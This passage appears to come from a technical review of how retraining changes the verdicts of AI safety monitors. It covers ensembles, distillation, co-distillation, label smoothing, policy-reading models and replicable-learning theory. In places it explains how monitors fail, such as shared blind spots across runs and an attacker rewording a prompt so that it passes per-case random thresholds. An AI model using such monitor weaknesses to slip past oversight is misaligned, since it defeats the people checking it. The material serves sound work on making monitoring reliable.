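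*Model Agreement via Anchoring* (Eaton, Goel and colleagues, 2026) uses the identity to prove a limit on how much separately trained models can disagree. If two models have the same error and averaging them would lower it by at most δ, then D is at most 4δ. Even two inaccurate models must give similar scores if their average is just as inaccurate. The developer doesn't have to build the average, because the proof requires only a limit on how accurate it could be.

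The remaining step is to put an upper bound on how much averaging models could improve on the individual models that a given learning method produces. Eaton and colleagues do this for four methods, assuming each model is trained on its own independent sample of data.

| Learning method | Limit on the mean squared difference |
|---|---|
| Stacking k models | 4 × (expected error with k models − expected error with 2k) |
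| Gradient boosting for k rounds | shrinks in proportion to 1/k, plus a term for imperfect steps |
| Neural networks with n hidden units | 4 × (lowest error with n units − lowest error with 2n + ε) |
| Regression trees of depth d | 4 × (lowest error at depth d − lowest error at depth 2d + ε) |

Stacking trains k models separately and fits a linear regression to weight them. The average of two stacks is a weighted combination of 2k models, so its error can't be lower than that of the best such combination. The expected mean squared difference between two independent stacks is therefore at most four times the drop in expected error from k models to 2k. If the expected error is 0.100 with ten models and 0.098 with twenty, that limit is 0.008 for two stacks of ten, which corresponds to a typical difference of at most about 0.09 between their scores. Eaton and colleagues construct examples that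 come arbitrarily close to the factor of four, so no smaller factor works in general.

They suggest doubling k until the error on held-out data stops falling much, which also makes sense for accuracy. The error must level off eventually, but the k by which this is guaranteed can be impractically large. With labels between 0 and 1, the proof guarantees that doubling k lowers the error by at most 0.01 for some k no larger than 2¹⁰⁰.

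Gradient boosting adds small models one at a time, each chosen to correct the remaining errors. The main term in its disagreement bound is 32τ²/k, where τ is the total weight needed to form the best possible combination of small models. Since τ depends on the problem, Eaton and colleagues also analyse a variant in which the developer caps the weight, which reduces accuracy somewhat but increases agreement.

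For neural networks, the argument uses the fact that two networks with n hidden units can run side by side as one network with 2n, whose output is their average. In the table, ε is how far each trained network's error may exceed the lowest error that any network of its size could reach, however its units are connected. The weak point for safety monitors is that nobody knows the lowest error a network the size of a guard model could reach, so a developer can't verify that ε is small. The same problem applies to trees, though a thorough search for the lowest-error tree is more realistic when the trees are shallow.

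The results also concern scores, and small differences in scores can still flip verdicts. If a case scores more than m from the threshold in one run, a second run with the same threshold can flip it only by moving the score more than m. At most D/m² of cases can move that far, so

churn ≤ (share of cases within m of the threshold) + D/m².

With D = 0.008, m = 0.2 and 2% of cases within 0.2 of the threshold, churn is at most 22%. Actual churn would probably be much lower, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that.

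Rearranging the identity shows that averaging two runs reduces their mean squared error by exactly D/4. A developer can therefore find out how much averaging would help by measuring D on unlabelled traffic.

### Resampled training data

Black and colleagues mostly varied the seed in their ensembles, but developers often retrain because new data has arrived. Prastalo and Jablonka studied changes in the training data in *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (May 2026). Their nine tasks are scientific and unrelated to AI safety, and include predicting whether a molecule damages the liver or causes mutations. Each task has between 304 and 4,658 training examples, and the main experiments use small networks trained from scratch.

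Each network was trained ten times, each time on a different bootstrap sample of the same training pool. Accuracy differed between two runs by an average of 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points, depending on the task, while churn ranged from 8.0 to 21.8%. Churn was higher for rare classes. In one dataset on whether molecules pass from the blood into the brain, it was 18.0% for the 22% of molecules that don't and 5.2% for those that do. This matters for monitors because harmful cases are usually the rare class.

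The table gives churn for three of the tasks on one split of the data.

| Method | Enzyme inhibition (BACE) | Mutations (AMES) | Heat stability of porous materials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 16.1% | 15.2% | 21.8% |
| One network averaged over 20 random dropout choices | 16.4% | 17.0% | 20.1% |
| Five networks, same sample, different seeds | 15.8% | 14.6% | 17.2% |
| Two networks, different samples | 13.4% | 11.2% | 16.0% |
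| Five networks, different samples | 9.7% | 8.0% | 11.3% |
| Two networks trained to agree, different samples | 5.7% | 6.9% | 7.7% |

Averaging five networks that differ only in their seeds barely helped on most tasks. This averages out the effect of the seed, but all five networks learn from the same sample and share its peculiarities. Averaging five networks trained on different samples, a method called bagging, cut churn by 40 to 54% on every task without losing accuracy.

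The comparison is biased in favor of bagging, though. One bootstrap sample contains about 63% of the training pool, while five together contain about 99%. Two bagged ensembles are therefore trained on nearly all the same examples, whereas two ensembles that each use a single sample share only about 40% of the pool. Bagging would probably reduce churn by less if a developer collected an entirely new dataset for each retraining, because all five samples would then come from the new data.

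The last row of the table shows Prastalo and Jablonka's own method, twin-bootstrap, which trains two networks together and penalises them for giving different probabilities. It cut churn by a median of 65%. Accuracy fell by 0.7 points on average, but by 7.1 points on the heat-stability task. The same penalty reduced the accuracy of ChemBERTa, a pretrained chemistry model, by 11 to 18 points, so Prastalo and Jablonka had to make the penalty 30 times weaker. Monitors usually start from a pretrained model too, so anyone who tries the method on one will probably need to retune it.

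Prastalo and Jablonka also tested whether a developer can predict which verdicts will flip. They ranked cases by how much the runs disagreed and counted the flips among the highest-ranked 30%. With one extra training run, reviewing those cases would catch 48 to 83% of all flips, depending on the task. The paper's introduction reports 58 to 100%, but that range requires all ten runs. A single extra run is a useful but imperfect guide, since it agrees with the deployed model 58% of the time on a case with a vote share of 0.7.

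The entropy of one model's prediction, which is highest when its probability is close to 50%, is a signal that needs no extra run. The paper reports that one extra run beats entropy on every task. The top tenth of cases by disagreement contained 25 to 60% of the flips, against 21 to 47% for the top tenth by entropy. But the disagreement figures also appear to come from all ten runs. Ten runs disagree most when they split five to five, which makes 25 of the 45 pairs, or 55.6%, disagree. On the heat-stability task, where average churn is 21.8%, the top tenth of cases can therefore contain at most 0.1 × 55.6/21.8, or 25.5%, of the flips. The reported figure is 24.6%. A ranking based on one pair of runs could hardly come so close to the maximum, so the paper has not shown that a single extra run beats entropy.

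### Shared errors within an ensemble

Agreement among the runs in an ensemble does not show that their verdict is right. Prastalo and Jablonka warn that a consistently wrong model has the same low churn as a consistently right one. This is a particular worry for monitors because the runs in an ensemble usually start from the same base model and learn from the same labels.

Suppose a monitor misses 20% of attacks on average. If five training runs made independent mistakes, they would all miss the same attack only 0.03% of the time. But if half of those misses are attacks that no run on this base model detects, all five miss at least 10% of attacks. The toxicity classifiers appear to have been closer to the second case, since two runs shared roughly three quarters of their errors.

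Abstention doesn't solve this problem. In the earlier example, 95% of runs flag the transcript on half of all base models, and 5% flag it on the other half. On any one base model, a selective ensemble of ten runs gives a verdict 91% of the time, and that verdict is almost always the same. But an ensemble on another base model would give the opposite verdict half the time. The guarantee still holds because it covers only the majority verdict of the recipe, and the recipe includes the base model.

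Ensembles are still useful for getting the same verdicts from the next retraining on the same base model, but the objection does make a unanimous vote a weaker reason to trust a verdict. Adding runs from other base models would help, although the reward models that Eisenstein and colleagues studied shared a bias toward answers written as lists, even across five pretraining runs. A company that sends only split votes to human reviewers won't find the mistakes that all its runs share, so it should also have them check a random sample of the cases on which the runs agree.

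## Training each run to agree with the others

An ensemble combines the verdicts of monitors from several training runs, but the individual monitors still disagree as much as before. A developer who can deploy only one monitor needs each training run to produce a monitor that agrees with the others. The most direct approach is to remove randomness from training.

### Repeating a training run exactly

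Two runs end with identical weights only if every step of the computation is the same. The developer needs to fix the seeds, keep the same data, batch size, software versions, and type and number of GPUs, and use deterministic kernels, which are GPU routines that always add numbers in the same order.

Fixing the seeds removes only part of the churn. In 2021, Bhojanapalli and colleagues trained image classifiers on a GPU with both the starting weights and the data order fixed, and churn was still 3.7%, about half as much as with only the data order fixed. Khatri has since repeated the training of small probes exactly.

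Exact repetition stops working if the training set changes by even one example. A common shuffling method works from the last position to the first. At position i, it draws a random number u between 0 and 1 and swaps the example there with the one at position u × i, rounded up. If the seed produces 0.3, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1, the examples A, B, C and D come out in the order A, D, C, B. If the developer adds a fifth example, E, the same numbers give C, A, E, D, B, because each number now applies to a different position. With two examples per batch, no batch contains the same examples as before.

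Even if the developer keeps the old order and puts the new example, E, at the end, the second pass through the data will start from slightly different weights. Summers and Dinneen found that changing a single bit of one weight can eventually cause as much disagreement as a new seed. So adding one example can have much the same effect as changing the seed, although a short fine-tuning run may end before the difference has fully grown.

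Fixing the seed also leaves the vote shares unchanged. An exact repetition of a training run always gives the same verdict on a transcript. But if a small change to the data amounts to drawing a new run, a transcript that 70% of all possible runs would flag has a 42% chance of getting a different verdict, the same as without a fixed seed.

### Starting from the old monitor's weights

A warm start keeps the usual loss function but begins training from the old monitor's weights. It assumes that a good solution for the new data lies near those weights and that training will stop there.

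In *Churn Reduction via Distillation*, Jiang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2021) compared warm starts with other methods. (This is not the Jiang who related disagreement to error.) They trained a small network on 1,000 examples, added 1,000 more, trained a new network on all 2,000 and measured its churn against the old one. For each method, they reported the lowest churn at which the new network was at least as accurate as one trained from scratch.

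Warm starts never reached that accuracy on 11 of 24 datasets. A variant called shrink-perturb starts from a weighted average of the old weights and random ones. It reached that accuracy on all 24 datasets but usually reduced churn only a little.

A warm start also ties the new monitor to one predecessor. If two companies follow the same recipe but start from different monitors, each may see low churn from one version to the next while the two companies' monitors still differ in their verdicts.

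### Distillation from the old monitor

Distillation trains a new model on another model's probabilities. Let y be the label (1 for unsafe, 0 for safe), g the old monitor's probability that the case is unsafe, and h the new monitor's. The developer replaces the label with the soft target

t = λy + (1 − λ)g

and minimises −t log h − (1 − t) log(1 − h). With λ = 1 this is ordinary training, and with λ = 0 the new monitor only imitates the old one.

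Jiang and colleagues show that this is equivalent to limiting churn directly. Suppose a developer wants the lowest loss on the labels, subject to a limit on how far the new probabilities may move from the old ones. The standard method adds μ times the distance to the loss. If the distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a common measure of how much two probability distributions differ, the sum is, apart from a constant,

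−(y + μg) log h − (1 − y + μ(1 − g)) log(1 − h).

Dividing by 1 + μ gives the distillation loss with λ = 1/(1 + μ). But the limit applies to probabilities, so it restricts flips only indirectly.

The table uses the example of a nurse's question about overdose thresholds, which an annotator labelled unsafe and the old monitor scored at 0.55. It compares ordinary training on the hard label of 1 with training only to match the old score. The last column shows how much the loss exceeds its minimum.

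| New monitor's score | Loss with hard label 1 | Excess loss with soft target 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.02 |
| 0.55 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.29 | 0.09 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.69 |

With the hard label, a higher score always lowers the loss, so one run might stop at 0.75 and another at 0.95. The soft target pulls both back towards 0.55. If the monitor flags cases above 0.9, this keeps the two runs from giving different verdicts. If the threshold is 0.5, the soft target gives little protection, because dropping from 0.55 to 0.45 raises the loss by only 0.02.

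The larger benefit probably comes from groups of similar cases. Suppose the training data contain 100 such questions, of which annotators labelled 55 unsafe and 45 safe. A flexible network can memorise these labels, and each run may draw a different boundary between the two groups. If the old monitor gave all 100 questions a score of about 0.55, distillation gives them nearly the same target, so the new monitor has no boundary to learn between them.

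Distillation had the lowest churn on all 24 datasets in the main comparison, five of which appear below. None of the networks was an AI safety monitor, though the phishing detector does a similar job.

| Dataset | From scratch | Warm start | Shrink-perturb | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing websites | 4.4% | 4.2% | 4.0% | 2.9% |
| Electricity | 18.2% | 17.5% | 17.2% | 9.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 18.5% | less accurate | 17.1% | 11.9% |
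| SVHN (house numbers) | 32.1% | 26.9% | 27.4% | 22.6% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 52.0% | 47.6% | 46.4% | 29.1% |

Distillation was the best method less often in other settings. On the non-image datasets, it was best in about half the comparisons when the old network had been trained on only 100 examples.

A new network can also achieve low churn by copying the old one. On the eeg dataset, distillation cut churn from 48% to 2%. A network that differs from the old one on 2% of cases can be at most two percentage points more accurate. The distilled network was as accurate as the one trained from scratch, so doubling the data had improved accuracy by at most two points. Keeping the old network would have given almost the same accuracy with no churn.

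### Two models trained together

Distillation from an old monitor needs an old monitor. Co-distillation trains two networks at the same time and penalises differences between their probabilities. The version that Bhojanapalli and colleagues developed minimises

L(f₁) + L(f₂) + β · average of [KL(f₁‖f₂) + KL(f₂‖f₁)],

where L is the usual loss and β sets the strength of the penalty. For a yes-or-no verdict, the expression in brackets equals the difference between the two probabilities times the difference between their log-odds. After training, the developer keeps one network and discards the other, so each verdict costs no more than before.

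Averaging may explain why agreement within a pair produces agreement with networks from other pairs. Suppose a run's score on a case is m + a, where m is the average over all runs and a is that run's own deviation. If training moves two runs' scores to their midpoint, both become m + (a₁ + a₂)/2. When the deviations are independent, this score has half the variance of a single run's score, so scores from runs in different pairs typically differ by 71% as much as scores from runs trained alone. If churn shrinks in proportion to this difference, it falls by 29%.

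Bhojanapalli and colleagues trained image classifiers ten times with each method and measured churn between independent runs. The table shows churn, with accuracy in brackets.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Distilled from an ensemble of two | Co-distillation | Entropy penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5.7% (94.0%) | 4.5% (94.6%) | 4.3% (94.6%) | 5.6% (94.1%) |
| CIFAR-100 | 26.8% (73.3%) | 18.9% (76.3%) | 17.7% (76.6%) | 26.6% (73.2%) |
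| ImageNet | 15.2% (76.0%) | 12.9% (75.8%) | 11.5% (76.7%) | 14.9% (76.4%) |
| iNaturalist | 27.0% (61.0%) | 25.3% (61.1%) | 21.7% (61.6%) | 25.8% (62.7%) |
| SVHN | 14.3% (87.2%) | 9.8% (88.8%) | 8.5% (89.6%) | 14.1% (87.2%) |

Co-distillation cut churn by 19 to 41%, with an average of 29%. The match with the calculation is partly luck, because the penalty doesn't force the two networks to agree completely. The figures also slightly overstate how well the methods work, because each comes from the penalty strength that gave the lowest churn.

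The results for language models are similar but less consistent. Hidey, Liu and Goel (2022), in *Reducing Model Churn*, trained small BERT models to turn commands for a voice assistant into structured instructions. They trained each model ten times and counted any difference in the output as a disagreement. On a dataset called TOP, arbitrariness was 24.5% with ordinary training, 23.8% after distillation from an ensemble of three, and 19.6% with co-distillation. Average accuracy rose from 80.7% with ordinary training to 81.2% with distillation and 81.4% with co-distillation. The ensembles had an arbitrariness of only 13.8%, but needed three times the computation for every command.

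On another dataset, distillation from an ensemble raised arbitrariness from 26.4% to 28.6%. One possible reason is that the ensemble had trained on the same examples, so it would give nearly all its probability to the training labels and its soft targets would add little to those labels. Distillation helped on TOP when Hidey and colleagues replaced about 10% of the training labels with plausible mistakes from an earlier model. Arbitrariness was 34.9% with ordinary training, 27.6% with distillation and 21.6% with co-distillation.

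If both networks train on the same sample, co-distillation can't average out that sample's peculiarities. The twin-bootstrap method that Prastalo and Jablonka tested avoids this by giving each network its own sample. It also averages the two networks' predictions when the monitor is in use, so each verdict takes twice as much computation as it would with one network.

The penalty in that method was too strong for ChemBERTa and also for a pretrained image model, whose accuracy fell by 26 points. Prastalo and Jablonka had set its strength using one development dataset, choosing the highest value that lowered accuracy by at most two points. When they repeated this procedure for a network that takes molecular graphs as input, they got a weaker penalty that cut churn by 52% with no loss of accuracy.

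### Changing how confident the scores are

Entropy regularisation takes a different approach and tries to move scores away from the threshold. It minimises

(1 − α) · L(f) + α · average entropy of f(x),

where the entropy of a two-way score h is −h log h − (1 − h) log(1 − h), which is highest at 0.5. The extra term pushes scores above 0.5 up and scores below 0.5 down. This assumes that wider margins make flips rarer, but making every score more extreme doesn't by itself change any verdict at a threshold of 0.5. If two runs score a case at 0.45 and 0.55, the penalty may only turn these into 0.2 and 0.8.

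The penalty had a correspondingly small measured effect, reducing churn by 0.1 to 1.2 percentage points on the five image datasets. It also made the probabilities less trustworthy. On ImageNet, the average gap between the classifier's confidence and its accuracy grew from 3.7 to 6.2 points, while co-distillation reduced it to 2.4. The penalty could even cause flips in a monitor with a threshold of 0.975, since it pushes a score of 0.95 towards the threshold.

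Ordinary weight decay, which penalises large weights, reduced churn more. Without it, the CIFAR-10 classifiers had a churn of 8.4% instead of 5.7% and were less accurate.

Label smoothing makes the training targets less extreme. With two labels and a smoothing parameter a, the target becomes (1 − a)y + a/2, so a = 0.1 turns 1 into 0.95 and 0 into 0.05. In one of Hidey and colleagues' experiments, smoothing alone left arbitrariness almost unchanged (21.9% compared with 21.5%). Co-distillation alone lowered it to 20.5%, and the two methods together lowered it to 17.0%.

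Bahri and Jiang (2021), in *Locally Adaptive Label Smoothing for Predictive Churn*, use the labels of similar cases as well. They train a first network, find each example's k nearest neighbours in that network's outputs, and train a second network on the target

(1 − a)y + a[b/2 + (1 − b)η],

where η is the average label of the neighbours and b controls how much of the smoothing is uniform. Suppose an annotator labelled the nurse's question unsafe, and six of its ten nearest neighbours also have that label. With a = 0.9 and b = 0.1, its target is 0.1 + 0.9 × (0.05 + 0.54), or 0.63.

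The method assumes that similar cases are about equally likely to be harmful. Bahri and Jiang prove that, under this assumption, η approaches the true probability as the dataset grows, if k grows at a suitable rate. A small k makes η noisy, and a large k brings in less similar cases. The assumption is questionable for monitors, because attackers write harmful prompts that resemble harmless ones.

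On the phishing dataset, local smoothing reduced churn between runs from 2.3% to 1.0% and raised accuracy from 96.3% to 96.7%. Uniform smoothing did nearly as well, with a churn of 1.3%. In recognising smiles in photographs, local smoothing cut churn from 7.3% to 5.5% and raised accuracy from 89.7% to 90.0%. These comparisons somewhat favour local smoothing, because Bahri and Jiang chose its three settings by test accuracy, while ordinary training had no equivalent settings.

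### Reconciling models after training

A developer who has already trained several models can edit their scores until they agree. Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026), in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, start with the two models that differ most on validation data. They collect the cases where one model scores higher than the other by more than a set amount, and use the labels to find which model is less accurate on those cases. They then shift that model's scores by

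w(ȳ − f̄) + (1 − w)(m̄ − f̄),

where f̄ is the model's average score on those cases, ȳ the share that are harmful, m̄ the average score of all the models, and w a weight between 0 and 1. For example, if f̄ = 0.70, ȳ = 0.52, m̄ = 0.58 and w = 0.5, the shift is −0.15.

The method keeps the correction only if it reduces the squared error enough. It then applies the same correction to new cases where the two models disagree in the same direction. This assumes that the models have the same biases on new cases as on the validation cases.

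The experiments used 25 models of several types, including decision forests and small neural networks, on four datasets about people, including one on income and one on reoffending. After reconciliation, the share of cases where two models' scores differed by more than 0.05 fell by 91 to 99.8%. Compared with averaging the models' scores, reconciliation changed accuracy by between −0.7 and +2.6%. A gap of 0.05 often doesn't flip a verdict, and Haghighat and colleagues report only relative changes, so the churn before and after reconciliation is unknown.

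The experiment also does not show that retraining would give the same verdicts. The 25 models agree after being used to edit each other's scores, but another 25 might agree on different verdicts. Applying the corrections to each new case requires scores from several models, unless the developer distils the result into a single model.

Before reconciling the models, the developer can optionally flip any training labels that contradict the models' average score. This would be dangerous for a monitor, because if every model gives a rare attack a low score, the attack is relabeled as harmless.

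### Agreement with a monitor that is wrong

The main objection to all these methods is that agreement preserves mistakes. Suppose the old monitor gives a new style of attack a score of 0.05, and the developer adds many correctly labelled examples of it. With distillation, the target for these examples is λ + (1 − λ) × 0.05, which exceeds a threshold of 0.5 only if λ is above 0.47. With a lower λ, a new monitor that matches its targets will still miss the attack, even though every label is right.

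Mistakes can also persist when no old monitor is involved. In the phishing experiment, with ordinary training, a second run correctly classified 29% of the sites that the first run got wrong. With local smoothing, it correctly classified only 16%. Each run was more accurate with smoothing, but only because there were fewer sites that just one run got wrong. The share of sites that both runs got wrong stayed at just under 3%.

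The anchor method, from 2016, trains the new monitor to match the old one only where the old one was right. It uses a soft target where the old verdict agrees with the label and the hard label everywhere else. It did worse than distillation on all 24 datasets that Jiang and colleagues tested. On the phishing data, its churn was 4.1%, compared with 2.9% for distillation.

The anchor method can make verdicts worse because a label can contradict a good score by chance. Suppose 55% of a group of similar questions are harmful, and the old monitor scores them all at 0.55, which is the best it can do. With a threshold of 0.5, it flags the whole group. The anchor method matches the old monitor's score only where its verdict agrees with the label, so the 55% with label 1 get the target 0.55 and the other 45% get the target 0. The average target is 0.55 × 0.55, or about 0.30, so the new monitor passes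 the whole group, even though flagging it would be right more often.

This calculation assumes that the old monitor's probabilities are accurate. For the new style of attack, which the old monitor consistently scored at 0.05, the hard labels would be correct and helpful. A sensible compromise is to distil on most cases but use hard labels for groups of mistakes that people have confirmed.

That compromise requires labels, which are scarce in a deployed system. Without them, a developer can only train the new monitor to match the old one on all traffic or on none of it. Bahri and Jiang point out that true labels often have to come from people, so companies pay reviewers to judge the cases on which the old and new models disagree. Reducing churn makes that review cheaper, but the review never covers an attack that both monitors miss.

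### Monitors that read a written policy

Some retraining is avoidable. If a company changes its rules on medical advice, for example, an ordinary classifier needs new labels and a new training run. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) describes gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models that read a written policy along with each case and reason about whether the case breaks it. The company can edit the policy without retraining the models, so the change introduces no new seed or data order.

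OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled examples can still be more accurate than policy-reading models, especially on complex risks. It also says that policy-reading models can take a lot of time and computation, which makes it hard to check everything on a platform. OpenAI uses smaller, faster classifiers to choose what a similar internal model reads. If a company copies this arrangement, retraining its classifiers can change which cases reach the policy-reading model.

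In OpenAI's internal test, each model received several policies at once and had to be right about all of them. The larger model managed this in 46.3% of cases and the smaller one in 43.6%. The test is harsh, since a model that was right 86% of the time on each of five policies, with independent mistakes, would get all five right in only 47% of cases. The larger model still scored well above the model it was fine-tuned from, which got 32.5%.

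Keeping the weights fixed doesn't guarantee stable verdicts either, because random sampling can vary the reasoning the models write before answering. OpenAI warns that this reasoning can contain invented content, including language that doesn't reflect the supplied policy. Editing a policy's section on medical advice might also change verdicts about weapons, because the model reads the whole policy. OpenAI did not report how often verdicts change for either reason, but a company could find out by running the old and new policies on the same cases and counting the verdicts that change in categories the edit left alone.

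## Replicability as a provable property of a learning algorithm

Co-distillation reduced churn in experiments, but experiments can't guarantee how often two runs will agree on another task. Learning theorists have therefore looked for training algorithms with a provable guarantee. Impagliazzo, Lei and colleagues (2022), in *Reproducibility in Learning*, proposed the definition that most of this work uses. A learning algorithm A is ρ-replicable if

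Pr[A(S₁; r) = A(S₂; r)] ≥ 1 − ρ.

Here S₁ and S₂ are training sets drawn independently from the same source of data, and r is a string of random numbers that both runs use. With ρ = 0.05, two companies that collect their own examples from the same kind of traffic and use the same random string get the same monitor at least 95% of the time. Two monitors are the same if they give the same verdict on every possible input, including inputs that never occur. The guarantee must hold for every possible source of data.

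Other kinds of repetition differ in what the two runs share.

| Training data | Random string | Name for agreement between the runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | Exact repetition |
| Same | New | Pseudodeterminism |
| New | Same | Replicability |
| New | New | Global stability |

A regularised logistic probe trained to full convergence is pseudodeterministic, but it isn't replicable, because a new training set moves its single solution slightly. A replicable algorithm needs a further step that removes these small differences.

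Larsen, Mathiasen and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Sample Complexity of Replicable Realizable PAC Learning* that replicability would let outsiders check that a developer had not cherry-picked the training data. The outsiders could collect their own data and see whether they get the same model.

### Rounding to a shared random grid

Suppose two companies estimate what share of flagged conversations are really harmful. One gets 0.495 from its sample and the other gets 0.505. If each rounds its estimate to the midpoint of the interval it falls in, 0.4–0.5 or 0.5–0.6, they report 0.45 and 0.55. More data doesn't solve this problem, because if the true share is exactly 0.5, even very precise estimates fall on opposite sides of the boundary about half the time.

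Randomised rounding shifts the grid by a random offset that both companies use. With an offset of 0.03, the nearest boundaries are 0.43 and 0.53, so both companies report 0.48. They report different values only if a boundary falls between their estimates. The boundaries are 0.1 apart and the estimates 0.01 apart, so this happens with probability 0.01/0.1, or 10%.

Rounding makes the result more replicable but less accurate. It can move an estimate by up to 0.05, half the grid spacing. If the original estimate was within 0.005 of the truth, the reported value can be off by up to 0.055, 11 times as much.

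More generally, if the estimates are within t of the truth and the grid spacing is α, the companies disagree with probability at most 2t/α, and their error is at most t + α/2. To disagree less often without losing accuracy, they need a smaller t, and halving t takes four times as much data. By a standard bound, 876 examples are enough to estimate within 0.055 of the truth with 99% probability, while estimating within 0.005 takes about 106,000. The 1% risk that each run's estimate falls outside that distance can raise the 10% disagreement probability by up to 2 percentage points. Impagliazzo and colleagues prove that no method avoids this data requirement, which grows in proportion to 1/ρ².

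### Why the random string has to be shared

If each company drew its own offset, their reported values would almost never match. Every other accurate method also provably fails for some true share p if the runs share no randomness.

As p rises gradually from 0.2 to 0.8, the probability of reporting any particular value changes smoothly, because a tiny change in p hardly affects the sample. If one value came out more than half the time at every p, it would have to be the same value throughout, because a second value's probability can't rise above one half until the first's has fallen below it. But an accurate method must report something near 0.2 at one end and near 0.8 at the other. So at some p, no value comes out more than half the time, and two independent runs agree at most half the time.

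With a shared offset, some values of p still lie on a boundary, but the offset determines which ones. Any particular p is therefore unlikely to be near a boundary.

*Replicability and Stability in Learning* (Chase, Moran and Yehudayoff, 2023) shows that the problem becomes severe for larger tasks. Suppose there are 100 kinds of request, each either always harmful or always harmless, and the developer doesn't know in advance which are harmful or how common each kind is. Without shared randomness, and with a strict enough accuracy requirement, every training algorithm has some mix of requests for which it produces no single monitor more than about 1% of the time. With a shared random string, 99% agreement is possible. The paper also proves that an algorithm without shared randomness can limit the variation by nearly always returning one of a fixed list of 100 accurate monitors.

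### Rounding a whole monitor

Rounding a monitor's weights one at a time works badly because there are so many of them. If each of 2,048 weights in a classification head had a 10% chance of a mismatch, the chance that all of them matched would be practically zero. To keep the chance of any mismatch below 10%, the chance for each weight would have to be about 0.005%.

*From Generative to Episodic* (2025), a paper on reinforcement learning, describes a better method that rounds the whole vector at once and uses a random rotation. The risk of a mismatch then depends on the straight-line distance between the two weight vectors. If every weight differs by t, that distance is about 45t, whereas the risk from rounding each weight separately depends on the sum of the differences, which is 2,048t. A logarithmic factor makes the improvement slightly smaller in practice.

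Another approach is to choose from a finite list of M candidate monitors. *Strictly Replicable Realizable Learning* (Zhang, 2026) analyses an algorithm that does this. A candidate that makes C mistakes on the training set gets a weight of (1 − C/B)ᵏ, or zero if C exceeds a cut-off B. For each candidate, both runs use the same random number E, drawn from an exponential distribution. Each run returns the candidate with the lowest ratio of E to weight.

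Suppose there are two candidates, B is 20 and k is 4. The first candidate makes one mistake on company 1's data and two on company 2's, and the second candidate does the reverse. If each company chose the candidate with fewer mistakes on its own data, they would get different monitors. In Zhang's algorithm, a candidate's weight is 0.81 with one mistake and 0.66 with two, and the companies get different monitors only 11% of the time.

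Zhang's guarantee assumes that one candidate is perfect. For the hardest list of M candidates, the number of examples needed is then proportional to

((log M)²/ρ² + log(1/δ))/ε,

where ε is the permitted error rate and δ the risk of exceeding it. Ordinary learning needs only (log M + log(1/δ))/ε. If each candidate is a combination of yes-or-no choices, doubling the number of choices doubles the data for ordinary learning but roughly quadruples it for replicable learning.

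Zhang's result is recent and appears in a single-author preprint. If the proof is correct, it rules out a tentative conjecture by Larsen and colleagues that the dependence on ρ might be only 1/ρ.

### Equal verdicts instead of identical monitors

Strict replicability is impossible for some very simple monitors. Suppose each transcript has a real-valued score, and the developer only has to learn the threshold above which transcripts are harmful. *Approximate Replicability in Learning* (Hopkins, Impagliazzo and Ye, 2026) cites earlier proofs that no replicable algorithm can learn this threshold for every source of data. Rounding the threshold to a grid fails because nearly all the traffic might score within a single grid interval, so that moving the threshold by half an interval changes most verdicts. A finer grid fails in the same way on other data.

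They therefore define two weaker guarantees about verdicts. An algorithm is ρ-pointwise replicable if, for any given case, two monitors trained on fresh data with a shared random string give opposite verdicts with probability below ρ. It is (ρ, γ)-approximately replicable if the churn between the two monitors exceeds γ with probability below ρ.

Pointwise replicability is more useful than approximate replicability when harmful transcripts are rare, because its guarantee applies to each harmful transcript separately. If 1% of transcripts are harmful and γ is 1%, two monitors could disagree on every harmful transcript and still satisfy the approximate guarantee.

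To achieve replicability, Hopkins and colleagues train many monitors on separate training sets and compute each case's vote share. They compare that share with a random threshold between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each case and shared between runs. If two companies measure vote shares of 0.48 and 0.52, majority voting gives opposite verdicts, but a random threshold does so only 4% of the time, when it falls between the two shares. Suppose each company trains 100 monitors and a case's true vote share is 0.5. Their measured shares differ by 0.056 on average, so they disagree 5.6% of the time, compared with about 50% under majority voting.

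Drawing the threshold from a shared random string makes verdicts repeatable, but they still depend on chance. A harmful transcript that 90% of monitors would flag has a 10% chance of passing, because the threshold may land above 0.9. If it does, every company using the same string would miss that transcript. A majority vote of 100 monitors would almost certainly catch it.

Attackers can also exploit the separate thresholds. If an attack has a vote share of 0.9 however it is worded, an attacker who tries ten wordings has a 65% chance of getting at least one past the monitor, because each wording gets a new threshold.

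Random thresholds can also badly reduce accuracy when a few inputs make up most of the traffic, because an unlucky draw for one of them affects many cases. The algorithm in an earlier version of the paper had this flaw, which a reviewer showed with a counterexample using only two inputs. The corrected algorithm learns the labels of common inputs directly and uses random thresholds for the rest.

The figures in the table depend on the VC dimension d, the largest number of cases that the available monitors can label in every possible combination. For a linear probe with 4,096 weights and no constant term, d is 4,096. The figures are for an error rate at most 10 percentage points above the best possible (α = 0.1), with ρ = γ = 0.1. They omit constants and logarithmic factors, so only the comparison between rows is meaningful.

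| Guarantee | Formula | Labelled examples |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | d/α² | 0.4 million |
| Pointwise replicability | d/(ρ²α²) + 1/(ρ²α⁴) | 42 million |
| Approximate replicability | d/(ρ²α²) + 1/ρ⁵ + 1/(ρ²α⁴) + 1/(ρ⁴α²) | 43 million |
| Identical monitors, with shared unlabelled data | d²/(ρ²α²) | 168 billion |

The weaker guarantees require about 100 times as much data as accuracy alone. Identical monitors require about 4,000 times as much as the weaker guarantees, even though the two runs in that row also share some 41,000 unlabelled examples. Hopkins and colleagues compare this sharing to fine-tuning from the same public model, which is how most monitors begin.

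All these guarantees need shared randomness. Hopkins and colleagues prove that this holds even if the two monitors only have to agree on half of the traffic.

### Applying the theory to monitors

A developer can test any monitor's training recipe against these definitions by collecting two fresh training sets, training on each with the same seed, and measuring churn. If 30 such pairs all have churn below 1%, the probability that another pair would exceed 1% is probably under 10%. The test covers only the developer's own traffic, but the definitions apply to every source of data.

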